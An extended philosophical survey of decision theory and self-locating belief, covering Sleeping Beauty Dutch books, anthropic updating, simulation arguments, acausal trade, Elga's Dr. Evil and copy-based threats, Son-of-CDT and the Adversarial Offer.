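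Fallenstein calls Psy-Kosh's problem a "probably counterfactual mugging". The benefit of the better policy lies mostly in worlds that the agent's evidence makes improbable, whereas in Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the benefit of paying lies in a world that the evidence rules out. *SUDT* argues that your choice can matter even where the coin landed tails and someone else became the decider, because that person reasons as you do. A causal agent won't accept this, since its answer doesn't affect what the other person says.

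The self-confirming linkings of Armstrong (2011) would let Psy-Kosh's deciders expect to all give the same answer. But they reach nay only if they also evaluate that joint answer with the coin's original probabilities, because even with this expectation, the updated 90% leads to yea.

### A sure loss for evidential agents

All the mugged copies can still hope that the coin landed heads. A Dutch book, by contrast, is a set of bets that the agent is willing to accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. In Christopher Hitchcock's example, Sleeping Beauty pays $15 before the experiment for a bet that returns $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can pay $10 for a bet that returns $20 if the coin landed heads. A causal halfer considers every bet fair, but accepting them all loses her $5 whether she wakes once or twice.

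An evidential halfer refuses the waking bet because she counts it twice after tails. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing in this way, arguing that CDT is unsuitable for Sleeping Beauty. But Conitzer had already shown that switching to EDT doesn't make a halfer safe.

In his variant, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and remembers nothing in between. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells her a bet that costs $20 and pays $42 if the second coin lands on "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another bet that costs $24 and pays $33 if the second coin landed on "opposite".

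| | Second coin lands on "grey" | Second coin lands on "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | +$22 | −$20 |
| Bets on waking | −$24 | +$9 and +$9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

The bet before the experiment is worth $1 on average, and any Beauty should accept it. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three possibilities remain: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each contains exactly one waking in a white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each has probability 1/3, which makes Beauty 2/3 sure of "opposite".

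CDT: ⅔ × $33 − $24 = −$2, so she refuses

EDT: ⅔ × $18 − ⅓ × $24 = +$4, so she accepts

The evidential calculation assumes that if she accepts in a white room, she also accepts in a black one. By the same reasoning she accepts in a black room, so she is certain to lose $2. Conitzer explains her mistake as looking at a biased sample of the wakings in black rooms. She counts the bets that she would win in a black room if the coin landed on "opposite". But she leaves out the case in which accepting in a black room loses money, where she wakes first in a black room and then in a grey one, because seeing white rules it out.

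Briggs argued that halfers who follow EDT are immune to Dutch books, but the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. An evidential halfer could try to restore this immunity by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible. If we see someone being kind to the person on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. We could also stipulate that a brain scan has shown that colour doesn't influence Beauty's decisions. The link doesn't have to be strong, since she takes the bet if accepting in one room raises the probability that she accepts in the other by more than a third.

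The bookmaker has no unfair advantage, because he needs to know only the colour of the room, which Beauty can see too. She accepts his bets even if she knows his whole strategy. The trick doesn't depend on memory loss either. Conitzer replaces the white-room and black-room wakings with two women who think alike and share a bank account, and they lose the same $2. He concedes that a loss to a group is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss to one person, although these two women want exactly the same thing. He also says that the argument doesn't seem to apply where a choice is evidence about something other than similar choices, such as a brain lesion or a predictor's forecast.

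### Whether a loss shows a mistake

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, denies that such losses show the agent's beliefs or choices to be wrong. He takes an example from Briggs that catches evidential thirders. With a sweetener of ten cents, Beauty's first bet wins $15.20 after heads and loses $14.90 after tails. At each waking, a second bet loses $19.90 after heads and wins $5.10 after tails. An evidential thirder values the waking bet at

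⅓ × (−$19.90) + ⅔ × 2 × $5.10 ≈ +$0.17

so she accepts, and ends up $4.70 poorer whichever way the coin landed.

For DiGiovanni, Beauty's choice depends on whether she can commit herself before the experiment. If she can, she sees that the two bets together guarantee a loss and commits to taking only the first, so nobody can exploit her. If she can't, she wakes with new beliefs and only the second bet to decide on. That bet looks good by her new beliefs, and whatever she bought on Sunday is irrelevant. Taking both bets is a mistake by her earlier beliefs, but she no longer holds those, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to choose as though she did.

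DiGiovanni also thinks it odd to choose rules for forming beliefs by how they affect one's bets. Someone unsure between CDT and EDT would have to adjust her credence about the coin to suit her views about rational choice. Whether the rule worked would also depend on how much she cared about her copies. He holds that thirding and the kind of halfing that takes account of all observers each have independent support, which remains when someone offers a bet.

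Refusing to update can also make an evidential agent choose badly, as Conitzer's bets show. DiGiovanni gives another example. If a coin lands heads, one of ten people, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins $2 after heads and loses $1 after tails. Someone who still has a 50% credence in heads after seeing her red jacket, and who cares only about her own money, expects to gain $0.50 and accepts. But before the coin is tossed, a policy of accepting can be expected to lose her $0.40. She would refuse if she counted all ten people's losses, so keeping the original credence gives good results only for agents who care about the others and expect them to choose alike.

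In the comments, Wei Dai objects that agents who expect to face such problems would modify themselves to stop updating. Most decisions in the universe would then come from agents who don't update, which would be surprising if updating were correct. DiGiovanni answers that, unlike him, those agents had predecessors who bound them not to update. Another commenter objects that combining thirding with EDT counts the extra wakings twice. DiGiovanni replies that thirding is a rule about what to believe, while EDT is a rule about what to do.

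DiGiovanni has a good case that an agent can be consistent at each moment and still lose over time. Defenders of two-boxing say much the same about becoming disposed to one-box beforehand, and anyone who agrees with them can't treat every loss from the earlier standpoint as proof of irrationality. But causal thirders don't need this argument for Briggs's and Conitzer's bets, because they refuse both. They value the waking bet in Briggs's example at −$3.23.

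### Double counting without unusual experiments

The dispute continued in 2026, when Finnveden wrote in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* that evidential agents who update make "surely-avoidable accounting errors", even in mundane situations. In an example from Paul Christiano, which DiGiovanni also discusses, a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that a mathematical statement is true. The agent had thought the statement 50% likely to be true. A bet on the statement wins $1 if it is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

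An agent who is now 99% confident should expect to lose about $9 on the bet, and a causal agent declines it. But suppose the universe is large enough to contain many copies of the agent, each with its own calculator, and that the agent cares about all their winnings. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies have seen the answer "true" and will bet as the agent does. If it is false, only 1% have. For each copy in the universe, EDT with updating values the bet at

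0.99 × 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01 × $1,000 ≈ +$0.88

The agent accepts, although the policy has an expected loss of about $4.50 per copy when evaluated in advance. It uses the calculator's answer once to form its belief and again to count the copies who will bet.

Finnveden's preferred remedy is for an evidential agent to keep its prior probabilities and use its observations only to determine which copies' choices it controls. He admits this is hard for a real agent, which has no complete and coherent prior. It has to build one by reasoning, and he thinks learning a mathematical proof can cause similar double counting.

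A reply from April 2026 defends updating and cites DiGiovanni. It denies that the bet on the calculator is an obvious mistake, but concedes that another of Finnveden's examples is troubling. An agent who wants to raise money for charity can donate $10 or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. The agent can also cheaply create 1,000 copies of itself in its present state of mind, and plans to do so only if the ticket wins. The expected number of instances is 10.01 from winning and 0.99 from losing. Conditional on following this plan, an evidential thirder is therefore 91% confident of winning and values the ticket at $91.

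The reply attributes the mistake to EDT's rule of choosing whatever would be the best news, and recommends a theory that evaluates decisions by their effects instead of giving up updating. CDT with thirding already avoids this mistake. If the agent is the original, the ticket costs $10 and is worth $1. If it is one of the copies, the lottery is over and its choice can't affect the result.

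## Simulators who reward or punish, and threats to create copies

*Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) presents a general simulation argument that leaves open who the simulators are and what they want. A causal agent can still ask whether an act's effects would outlast a simulation and how the simulators might react to the act.

### Short simulations and the distant future

Suppose an agent has enough money for only one of two projects. The first does an amount of good V, but only centuries from now, and the second does an amount b within a few years. There is one real history and N simulations of it, and the simulators stop each simulation after a few decades. In all N + 1 histories, an instance of the agent faces this same choice and cares about the people around it, whether or not they are simulated.

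The long-run project achieves nothing in a simulation. The agent's credence that it is real is 1/(N + 1), so under CDT the projects are worth:

long-run project: V ÷ (N + 1)

short-run project: b

If all the instances follow the same policy, the long-run project produces V once, while the short-run project produces b in each of the N + 1 histories. The long-run project is therefore better only if V is more than (N + 1) × b, which is the same threshold as before. With 999 simulations, V has to be more than 1,000 times b on either calculation. An agent who cared only about the real history could ignore the simulations, because they would divide both values by N + 1.

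Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies this reasoning to altruists who think the distant future matters astronomically more than the present. He does the calculation once with CDT and the self-sampling assumption, and once by treating the agent as all its copies together. Both give the same ratio:

long-run value ÷ short-run value = T × D ÷ (r + F)

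T is how much more it matters to influence a year of experience in the far future than a year of experience now. D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future. The ratio r is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two divided by the amount of experience in the far future. F is the fraction of far-future experience that belongs to simulations of planets about to colonise space.

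If there are no such simulations, F is zero and the ratio grows without limit as the future gets larger and r gets smaller. If there are such simulations, the ratio can't exceed T × D ÷ F. Tomasik's rough guesses are 10,000 for T, 1/1,000 for D and one in a million for F, which make the long run about ten million times as important as the short run. With no simulations and an r of 10⁻³⁰, the same T and D would make it 10³¹ times as important. He stresses that other inputs could make the short run more important.

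Someone might reply that we can't be sure there are any simulations, and that even a modest chance of being real justifies the long-run project when the real future is so large. Tomasik thinks this might work for an agent that considers itself only one of its copies, but not for one that recognises that it decides for all of them. However, the reply can also fail for the first kind of agent if it is a causal thirder. In the earlier case, there is one real history and, with equal probability, either no simulated histories or 99. A causal halfer has a credence of 50.5% in being real and chooses the long-run project if V is more than about twice b. A causal thirder's credence is about 2%, so V must be more than 50.5 times b. This is also the threshold for the policy that is best in advance, since the expected number of histories is 50.5.

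A few of the simulations could have long futures, and then the long-run project would do some good there too. Tomasik expects short simulations to outnumber long ones because the same computing power can run many more of them, and because long simulations would probably contain civilisations that ran short ones. Another objection is that identical good deeds in identical histories might count only once. The short-run project would then lose the advantage of being repeated. Tomasik rejects this view using an argument from Bostrom. In an infinite universe, every possible experience probably exists somewhere already, so if duplicates didn't count, nothing we did could change which experiences counted.

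### Guessing what the simulators want

Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, had already argued that people should base decisions on a weighted average over the worlds they might live in, so any credence in being simulated should have some influence on what they do. To guess what future simulators would want, he looks at why people make simulations now, and supposes that much of the motive will be entertainment.

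His example is a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, which lasts one night and is run for one guest from the future. If the guest goes for a walk in the city, the simulators might erase the people at the party and create people in the street instead. A simulated partygoer has no need to save for retirement, since the simulation ends that night, but one who wanted to live as long as possible should keep the guest amused and indoors.

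Nobody knows that they are at such a party, but Hanson thinks that many of the simulations we might be in would favour similar behaviour. He advises living more for today, caring less about distant people (who may be only crude programs), taking part in pivotal events, being entertaining, and keeping any famous people nearby interested. If simulators like to play God and reward good behaviour, living a life they consider praiseworthy would also help.

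These reasons are causal and apply to selfish agents too. Even the hedonist who took both boxes in Newcomb's problem would have a reason to keep its simulators entertained, because they might otherwise switch it off.

In an email exchange with Hanson, Hal Finney counted 21 "if"s in the essay and objected that such speculation depends too much on the simulators' motives. Some of the essay's examples support him. If simulators end worlds where too many people suspect they are simulated, we should keep our suspicions to ourselves. But if many people in the simulators' past had the same suspicion, a world where too few people have it might look inaccurate to them.

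Tomasik describes a similar reversal. Someone who reduces wildlife populations to prevent suffering might save the simulators computing power, which they could use to run more worlds full of suffering animals. He also only weakly supports Hanson's advice about distant people. Simulators who create only you are probably rarer than those who simulate a wide range of people, so he would give only slightly more weight to people you can observe directly.

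Civilisations that create simulations also cannot be sure whether they are simulated themselves. Greene argues that they should consider the risk that their own simulators would shut them down for creating simulations, and that this risk makes it doubtful whether doing so has positive expected value. He also takes this as a reason to believe that our world is not simulated. That reason would be strongest if civilisations generally avoided creating simulations because of the risk, since there would then be few simulations.

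### Simulation-based trade

Simulators could also create simulations specifically to influence agents outside them. Imagine a civilisation that wants a distant agent to preserve a forest, which would cost the agent 1,000 units of whatever it values. The civilisation can't contact the agent, but it can run ten simulations of it and give 500 units to each simulated agent that preserves the simulated forest. The agent guesses all this, and gives a credence of 10/11 to being in one of the simulations, where preserving the forest costs it nothing. For a causal agent, preserving the forest is worth

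10/11 × 500 − 1/11 × 1,000 ≈ +364

It therefore preserves the forest. If the real agent reasons the same way, the real forest survives, although the civilisation has done nothing to it.

This is a form of acausal trade, in which parties who can't affect each other each do what the other wants because they expect the same in return. Here only the agent has a causal reason to cooperate, since it may be in a simulation where its act would bring it a reward. The civilisation's simulations have no effect on the distant agent, so a civilisation that followed CDT and was sure it was real wouldn't run them unless it could commit to the plan early enough for the agent to learn of the commitment before acting. Otherwise it would need an evidential or updateless reason to run them.

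Davidson (2026) argues in *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* that any simulation of our time would contain information useful to traders, such as who holds power after advanced AI arrives, what they value, and whether they want to trade. Davidson is replying to an imagined sceptic who thinks simulators might want entertainment or social science instead, and adds that people who ran simulations for fun could sell the information to neighbours who did want to trade.

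In the discussion that followed, one participant doubted that anyone can yet be confident that acausal trade happens. They argued that every decision theory has serious problems and that the simulators may follow one that doesn't recommend such trade. They added that we might have nothing the simulators want, or that the drawbacks of trading might outweigh the benefits. Another participant answered that you don't need to solve decision theory to be confident about this, just as you don't need to solve ethics to know that murder is wrong. They argued that it is enough for some powerful agents to follow a theory that permits trade, and that even CDT permits simulation-based trade. The first participant was unconvinced, pointing out that decision theorists had worked for half a century before anyone thought to investigate updateless choice.

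Civilisations might also free-ride. None can simulate all the others, so each might deal only with a sample and hope to receive benefits from civilisations that never checked whether it gave any. One suggested answer is that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each will be simulated a million times on average. They could then reward only those simulated civilisations that reward the civilisations *they* simulate. This would give a causal agent a reason to reward others, because it might itself be simulated and could earn a reward by being generous to its own simulations. The participant who suggested this wasn't sure that civilisations could reach such an arrangement.

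Others questioned Davidson's claim about entertainment. People often don't sell the information they produce, even when it would be useful to somebody else. Simulators looking for entertainment might also run the same event ten times and keep the most exciting version, so traders would learn less from it about what normally happens. Even if simulators did use the information to make deals, these might be ordinary bargains with their neighbours.

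Causal agents face a further difficulty because different simulators may want opposite things. Suppose a rival civilisation wants the forest cut down and also runs simulations of the agent, giving 500 units to each simulated agent that cuts down its forest. If the rival runs ten simulations, its rewards cancel the first civilisation's, and the agent cuts down the forest because preserving it costs 1,000 units. If the rival runs seven, the agent preserves the forest. The rival must run more than eight to make cutting it down the better choice. An agent who has no idea which acts the simulators reward, and considers opposite rewards equally likely, should choose as if there were no rewards.

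Trading partners may also not need to simulate each other. The forum essay *acausal normalcy* argues that they could instead write arguments or proofs about each other, which would take less computing power and avoid endless simulations within simulations. A causal agent that knew its partners did this would have no reason to take part, just as it has no reason to one-box when a predictor bases its prediction on the agent's genes.

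### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

A simulator can use punishments in the same way as rewards. Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagines that Dr. Evil is safe in a battlestation on the moon and about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup has the same experiences as Dr. Evil and is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders and torture him if he doesn't. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

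Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender. He relies on a principle he calls Indifference, under which an agent should give equal credence to two situations that belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. Dr. Evil should therefore think it 50% likely that he is Dup, and his plans aren't worth that risk of torture. The principle doesn't require people to give equal credence to being a brain in a vat in another possible world.

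To defend it, Elga considers a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. On waking, Al should have a credence of 10% in heads, and this should not change if he learns that he is Al. The controversial step is that it should also stay at 10% if he learns "either the coin landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am the duplicate".

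Elga supports this step with a version in which the researchers wake only one of the two men: Al after heads, or the duplicate after tails. The man who wakes is in the position of someone who learns the either-or statement, and Elga argues that he has learned nothing about the coin. If the credence in heads is 10% both for someone who learns that he is Al and for someone who learns the either-or statement, "tails and I am Al" must be as probable as "tails and I am the duplicate". The two possibilities after heads must also be equally probable, so Al should be 50% sure that he is Al.

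Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that this treats ignorance as knowledge of a probability. We have good reason to give each number on a fair roulette wheel the same probability, but no such reason to give a precise probability to a nuclear attack this century. Weatherson thinks "I am Dup" is more like the attack.

He also holds that the man who wakes has learned something relevant to the coin. He compares the man with Jane, whose friend rolls a die and bets on whichever of six horses matches the roll. Jane thinks the probability that the die landed on 2 is 1/6. Then she hears her friend celebrating a win. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and since she knows nothing about the horses, she may no longer have a precise probability for the die. Similarly, the man who wakes knows that the coin landed heads if and only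 if he is Al.

Weatherson's other main objection concerns infinitely many duplicates. Each duplicate has a serial number, and Dr. Evil erases its memory every fifty years forever, counting the erasures. A duplicate called Morgan knows neither her serial number nor her erasure count. Whatever her serial number is, infinitely many possible counts are larger and only finitely many are not, so Indifference makes her certain that her count is larger. But the same argument, starting from the count, makes her certain that her serial number is larger. To keep Indifference without contradiction, she must give up the plausible rule that if a claim has the same probability whichever of several possibilities is true, it has that probability now. Weatherson would instead give up Indifference and let an agent treat similar situations alike by giving each the same *range* of probabilities, such as 40% to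 60%.

Dr. Evil may still have to surrender. If torture is ten times as bad for him as giving up his plan, he should surrender when his credence in being Dup is above 1/11. Any value between 40% and 60% is high enough. Weatherson's objection matters only if the range extends below 1/11, and he allows ranges as wide as 0% to 100%.

Elga is uneasy about the conclusion for another reason. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each having the same experiences as him and each facing torture if it *did* surrender. After reading the message, he would think he was probably one of those brains. He would remember creating them, but Elga says he should trust this memory only as a record of what Dr. Evil did, not as proof that he is Dr. Evil. If the Force responded by creating thousands of brains, he could create millions. Elga finds it uncomfortable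 that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race", but he doesn't withdraw the principle. The race works like the contest over the forest, with the number of brains and the severity of the torture replacing the number of simulations and the size of the rewards.

Switching to EDT wouldn't help Dr. Evil. His surrender would be evidence that the other man surrenders too, but he doesn't care about the other man. Before the message arrived, however, he was sure he was the original and didn't care about any duplicates, so the best policy at that point was to ignore the message. The possibility of being a duplicate therefore moves a selfish causal agent away from the policy it would have chosen in advance.

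### Threats against many copies

Elga's case involves a selfish agent, a single duplicate, and a threat that doesn't depend on how the agent would respond. Two further cases change these features. A threatener demands something from the original agent, who would lose c by handing it over. The threatener also makes the demand of N copies of the agent, who can't tell themselves from the original, and inflicts a punishment of L on any copy that refuses. A copy that complies hands over nothing real. The original and the copies all want to minimise the total loss, including the copies' suffering.

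In one case, the threatener creates the copies and makes the threat whatever it expects the agent to do.

| Instance | Number | What paying causes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | N | +L |
| Original | 1 | −c |

Under CDT with thirding, paying is worth (N × L − c) ÷ (N + 1), so the agent pays when N × L is more than c. Halfing gives the same answer because the number of instances is fixed. The best policy in advance has the same threshold, since refusing loses N × L in total and paying loses c. EDT also gives this threshold. If c is 1,000 and L is 10, the threatener needs more than 100 copies to make the agent pay.

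If the copies' suffering doesn't count in advance, the best policy is to refuse, however many copies there are. But if each instance cares about its own suffering once it exists, a causal agent still gives in when N × L is more than c, which is Dr. Evil's position with more duplicates.

Adding copies reduces the weight that each instance gives to the real cost, just as adding simulations reduced the weight of the distant future. It doesn't make the threat any worse for a single instance, which can never lose more than L. A familiar defence against outrageous threats therefore has less force here. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to control the fate of an astronomical number of people and asks you for $5. Tomasik replies that in a universe with that many people, nearly everyone who seemed to be in your position would be facing a liar or hallucinating. The probability that your choice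 affects so many people falls as their number rises. But each copy here controls only its own punishment, so no instance has to believe that it has such extraordinary influence. The agent can still doubt that the threatener can create the copies.

In the other case, the threatener first simulates the agent hearing the demand. If the simulated agent refuses, the threatener gives up and creates no copies. If the simulated agent pays, the threatener creates N copies and threatens both the copies and the original. The best policy to choose in advance is to refuse, because refusing costs nothing and paying costs c.

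Refusing is ratifiable. An agent who expects to refuse and hears the demand must be in the prediction run. If it paid there, the threatener would go ahead, the N copies would refuse, and the total loss would be N × L.

But paying can be ratifiable too. If the agent expects to pay, there are N + 2 instances that hear the demand.

| Instance | Number | What refusing causes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction run | 1 | +c, because the threatener gives up |
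| Original | 1 | +c, because the agent keeps what it has |
| Copy | N | −L |

For a causal thirder, the advantage of paying is (N × L − 2c) ÷ (N + 2), so paying is ratifiable when N × L is more than 2c. With the same figures as before, this requires just over 200 copies. With 1,000 copies, each instance expects to be about 8 units better off by paying, although all of them would have avoided any loss if they had been disposed to refuse.

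An agent that randomises is harder to trap. If there are 1,000 copies and the agent expects each instance to pay independently with the same probability, it prefers paying only if that probability is above 5/9. With more copies, this threshold gets closer to 1/2 but never falls below it.

EDT recommends refusing. If all the instances choose alike, an agent that refuses loses nothing and an agent that pays loses c, whichever instance it is. Updateless choice also recommends refusing. The ordinary blackmailer who threatened $10,000 of damage could also keep a causal agent paying, but only with the power to do real damage. Someone who threatens to create copies needs only a computer, as long as the agent believes the threat and cares about the copies.

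An agent may not know whether a threatener would go ahead whatever the prediction run showed. Let u be the probability that it would. Judged in advance, refusing has an expected loss of u × N × L, while paying costs c. With 1,000 copies and the same figures, even an updateless agent should pay if u is above 10%. Threateners therefore gain by convincing people that they ignore predictions.

| | CDT with thirding | EDT | Best policy in advance |
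|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Evil, who cares only about himself | surrender | surrender | refuse |
| Threat made regardless, N × L above 2c | pay | pay | pay |
| Threat made only if the prediction run pays, N × L above 2c | pay or refuse | refuse | refuse |

A causal agent has a reason to do whatever the people who control its copies want, whether or not EDT or updateless choice recommends it. It also treats threats and rewards alike. In the forest case, a punishment of 500 for each simulated agent that cut down the forest would have given the agent the same reason to preserve the forest as a reward of 500 for each that didn't cut it down.

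## Should the agent change its theory or only its beliefs?

If the people who run an agent's copies can steer its choices, the agent has a practical reason to ask whether to go on following CDT. It could keep CDT and revise only its beliefs about which instance it is. It could bind or modify itself to follow a fixed policy from now on. Or it could give up CDT for EDT or an updateless theory.

Revising only the agent's beliefs is the smallest change, since an agent following CDT already weighs the effects of its acts by its credences. But CDT doesn't supply those credences, so the case for thirding has to come from outside the theory, as does a simulated agent's concern for the real payout.

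### Binding oneself before the prediction

CDT can also give an agent a reason to change its own decision rule, depending on when it can make the change. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that will be copied and will then face its copy in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, CDT recommends becoming an agent that cooperates with its copy, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If the agent can rewrite itself only after the copying, CDT recommends no change, even though the agent's preferences are the same, because the rewrite would no longer affect the copy.

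The agent that a causal agent would turn itself into is often called Son-of-CDT. It chooses as the original would have wanted at the moment of the change, counting only what depends causally on that change. In Newcomb's problem, according to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the new agent takes one box if the predictor examines it, but both if the predictor examined the original and worked out what successor it would create. A forecast made tomorrow from last week's scan doesn't depend on today's change either, so the date of the forecast is only a rough guide to what the new agent will do.

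Suppose the predictor filled the boxes at noon, after forecasting how the agent would rewrite itself at one o'clock. An agent that is sure it is real can't affect the contents by rewriting itself, and a rule of always taking one box would cost it $1,000. CDT therefore recommends a rule of taking one box except when the rewrite can't influence the forecast. Even if the agent knows that the predictor foresaw this exception and left the opaque box empty, it has no causal reason to drop the exception.

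*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows how expensive this can be in a case called Retro Blackmail. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the system $150 million each unless the system pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident the system will pay. After the researcher gets the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the system has a chance to commit to refusing.

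This commitment would prevent the blackmail if the researcher could foresee it. But the researcher's forecast is based on the original code, which the system can no longer affect. If the virus comes anyway, refusing will cost an extra $50 million. CDT therefore recommends against the commitment. A system that was certain the researcher expected it to pay would give up $49 million to avoid being committed.

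### Predictions that the real agent would regard as past

The possibility of being in a simulation changes this advice. Suppose the noon forecast came from a simulation that included the agent's one o'clock decision about how to rewrite itself. An agent making that decision may then be in the simulation, before the predictor has filled the real boxes. Leaving out the exception leads the predictor to put in the million if the agent is simulated, and costs $1,000 if the agent is real. An agent that cares about the real payout should therefore leave the exception out if its credence in being simulated is above 1/1001.

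In Retro Blackmail, the researcher might run the original program through everything the real system will see, including the demand for money. A system that expects to pay and hears the demand is then equally likely to be simulated or real. Refusing saves the real system $100 million if the system is simulated and costs an extra $50 million if it is real, for an average gain of $25 million. The system therefore refuses without any prior commitment. But paying becomes ratifiable again if the virus would cost the system more than $200 million.

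The agent's new beliefs therefore give it a causal reason to care about some forecasts that Son-of-CDT would ignore. They give it no such reason if the researcher proves what the system will do from its code, without running it, if a predictor works from genes or statistics, or if the agent has learned that it is real.

The run also has to include the decision that the agent is now making. Suppose the run begins when the boxes appear and contains no offer to self-modify. An agent considering such an offer then knows that it is the real agent, so CDT gives it no reason to commit to one-boxing. CDT even gives it a reason to remember the offer, because if it remembers the offer when it faces the boxes, it will know that it is real and can safely take both.

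### Choosing among ratifiable policies

Self-locating beliefs also don't determine which policy an agent should follow when several are ratifiable, as in the earlier problem where two simulated agents must both one-box. A CDT agent evaluates an act given what it expects its other instances to do, but CDT doesn't specify the initial expectation.

The agent can't settle this by adding up CDT's values for single acts. *Imperfect-Recall Games* points out that these values are a first-order approximation, which can be badly wrong about large changes of policy. In the problem with two simulations, an agent that expects to two-box finds that one-boxing loses about $333 on average at each of the three instances, so switching at all three seems to lose $1,000. In fact, the agent would gain $999,000 by switching at all three.

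A causal theorist could add the rule that the agent should follow the ratifiable policy that is best when judged in advance. All the instances want the same outcome, and once they expect to follow this policy, CDT gives none of them a reason to depart from it. An agent with no settled expectation about what it will do has to form one. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* describes an approach that treats a forgetful player as a team whose members act independently. Members who share a goal but can't communicate might sensibly look for the plan that is best for the team.

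The reply is that an agent following this rule already chooses as an updateless agent would whenever all the dependence comes from exact copies with the same evidence, because the best policy is then always ratifiable. In other cases, CDT can still rule out the best policy. If the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's genes and the agent is sure it isn't simulated, one-boxing is the best policy in advance but isn't ratifiable, so the agent takes both boxes. The rule therefore has the agent choose among policies without making it updateless in general.

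Some causal theorists have other reasons for such a rule. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses the philosopher Arif Ahmed's example, Newcomb Insurance. The open box is empty, and the closed box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

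An agent that trusts the predictor will bet that the forecast was right. Knowing this, it can stably decide to one-box and expect $125, or to two-box and expect $25. It can also remain undecided and expect $75. The post favours a "best-equilibrium" version of CDT, which recommends one-boxing. But comparing the two decisions by their expected payoffs of $125 and $25 treats each decision as evidence of the forecast, which CDT doesn't do when it compares acts.

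Whichever forecast was made, an agent that could choose both steps together would do better by reversing both its choice of boxes and its bet. After a forecast of one-boxing, for example, it would get $175 by two-boxing and betting that the forecast was wrong. According to the post, however, the agent controls only its present act and should treat its later acts like those of another person. This is a reasonable defence of CDT, but it makes the rule about ratifiable policies harder to justify. If the other instances are like other people, the agent can't choose a policy for them. It can only expect them to follow the best one, and it needs a reason to expect this.

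If an agent can bind itself before the predictor scans it, every instance of the agent will inherit the commitment. CDT therefore recommends committing outright to the best policy, provided the agent can find it.

### The Adversarial Offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem in which a causal agent makes a purchase that loses money on average, though it could walk away. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer can't randomise in a way that she can't foresee.

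Whatever she predicted, at least one box is full. The buyer's probabilities for the two boxes must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. Since the choice can't change the contents, CDT values buying that box at

½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more. But once the agent has bought a box, its choice is evidence that the seller predicted it. The box is then only 25% likely to be full, and the purchase is worth

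¼ × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

A causal agent can foresee this change of mind and still buy. An evidential agent counts the evidence before choosing and buys nothing.

The seller doesn't need to be especially accurate. If she is right 55% of the time, she can reduce the prize to $2.10. CDT then assigns one of the boxes an expected gain of at least 5 cents, although the buyer loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where most people are somewhat predictable. Over about 2.2 million rounds, an online program had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost.

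An earlier step turns the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A causal buyer who can't commit to Tuesday's choice knows it will buy a box and expects to lose $0.25, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept its money by refusing both offers.

Being able to commit on Monday would save the $0.20 but wouldn't make a causal buyer decline the boxes. The seller has already made her prediction by then, so CDT would recommend committing to buy a box. Before the prediction, it would recommend committing to buy neither. Son-of-CDT has the same limit.

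Now suppose that the seller makes her prediction by running one faithful simulation, and that the simulated and real buyers can randomise independently. If each buys either box with probability x, and so buys nothing with probability 1 − 2x, the real buyer's expected profit is

2x × (3(1 − x) − 1) = 4x − 6x²

This reaches its maximum of 2/3, or about $0.67, at x = 1/3. The buyer then takes each box a third of the time and declines a third of the time. To check that the policy is ratifiable, we compare buying a given box with buying nothing. The two instances always exist, so thirding gives each a credence of 1/2.

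| Where the agent is | What buying a given box causes | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| In the prediction run | The seller leaves that box empty, which costs the real buyer $3 if it buys the box, a one-in-three chance | −$1 |
| In reality | The agent pays $1 for a box that is full two-thirds of the time | +$1 |

The two effects cancel, so no instance can gain by deviating. No other policy is ratifiable in this version, so the agent does not have to choose among several ratifiable policies.

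This differs from Oesterheld and Conitzer's problem, which rules out unpredictable randomising and fixes the seller's accuracy at 75%. A single faithful run always matches the choice of a buyer that doesn't randomise, but under the best policy it matches the real choice only a third of the time. The seller now loses money on average, so she has no incentive to make the offer.

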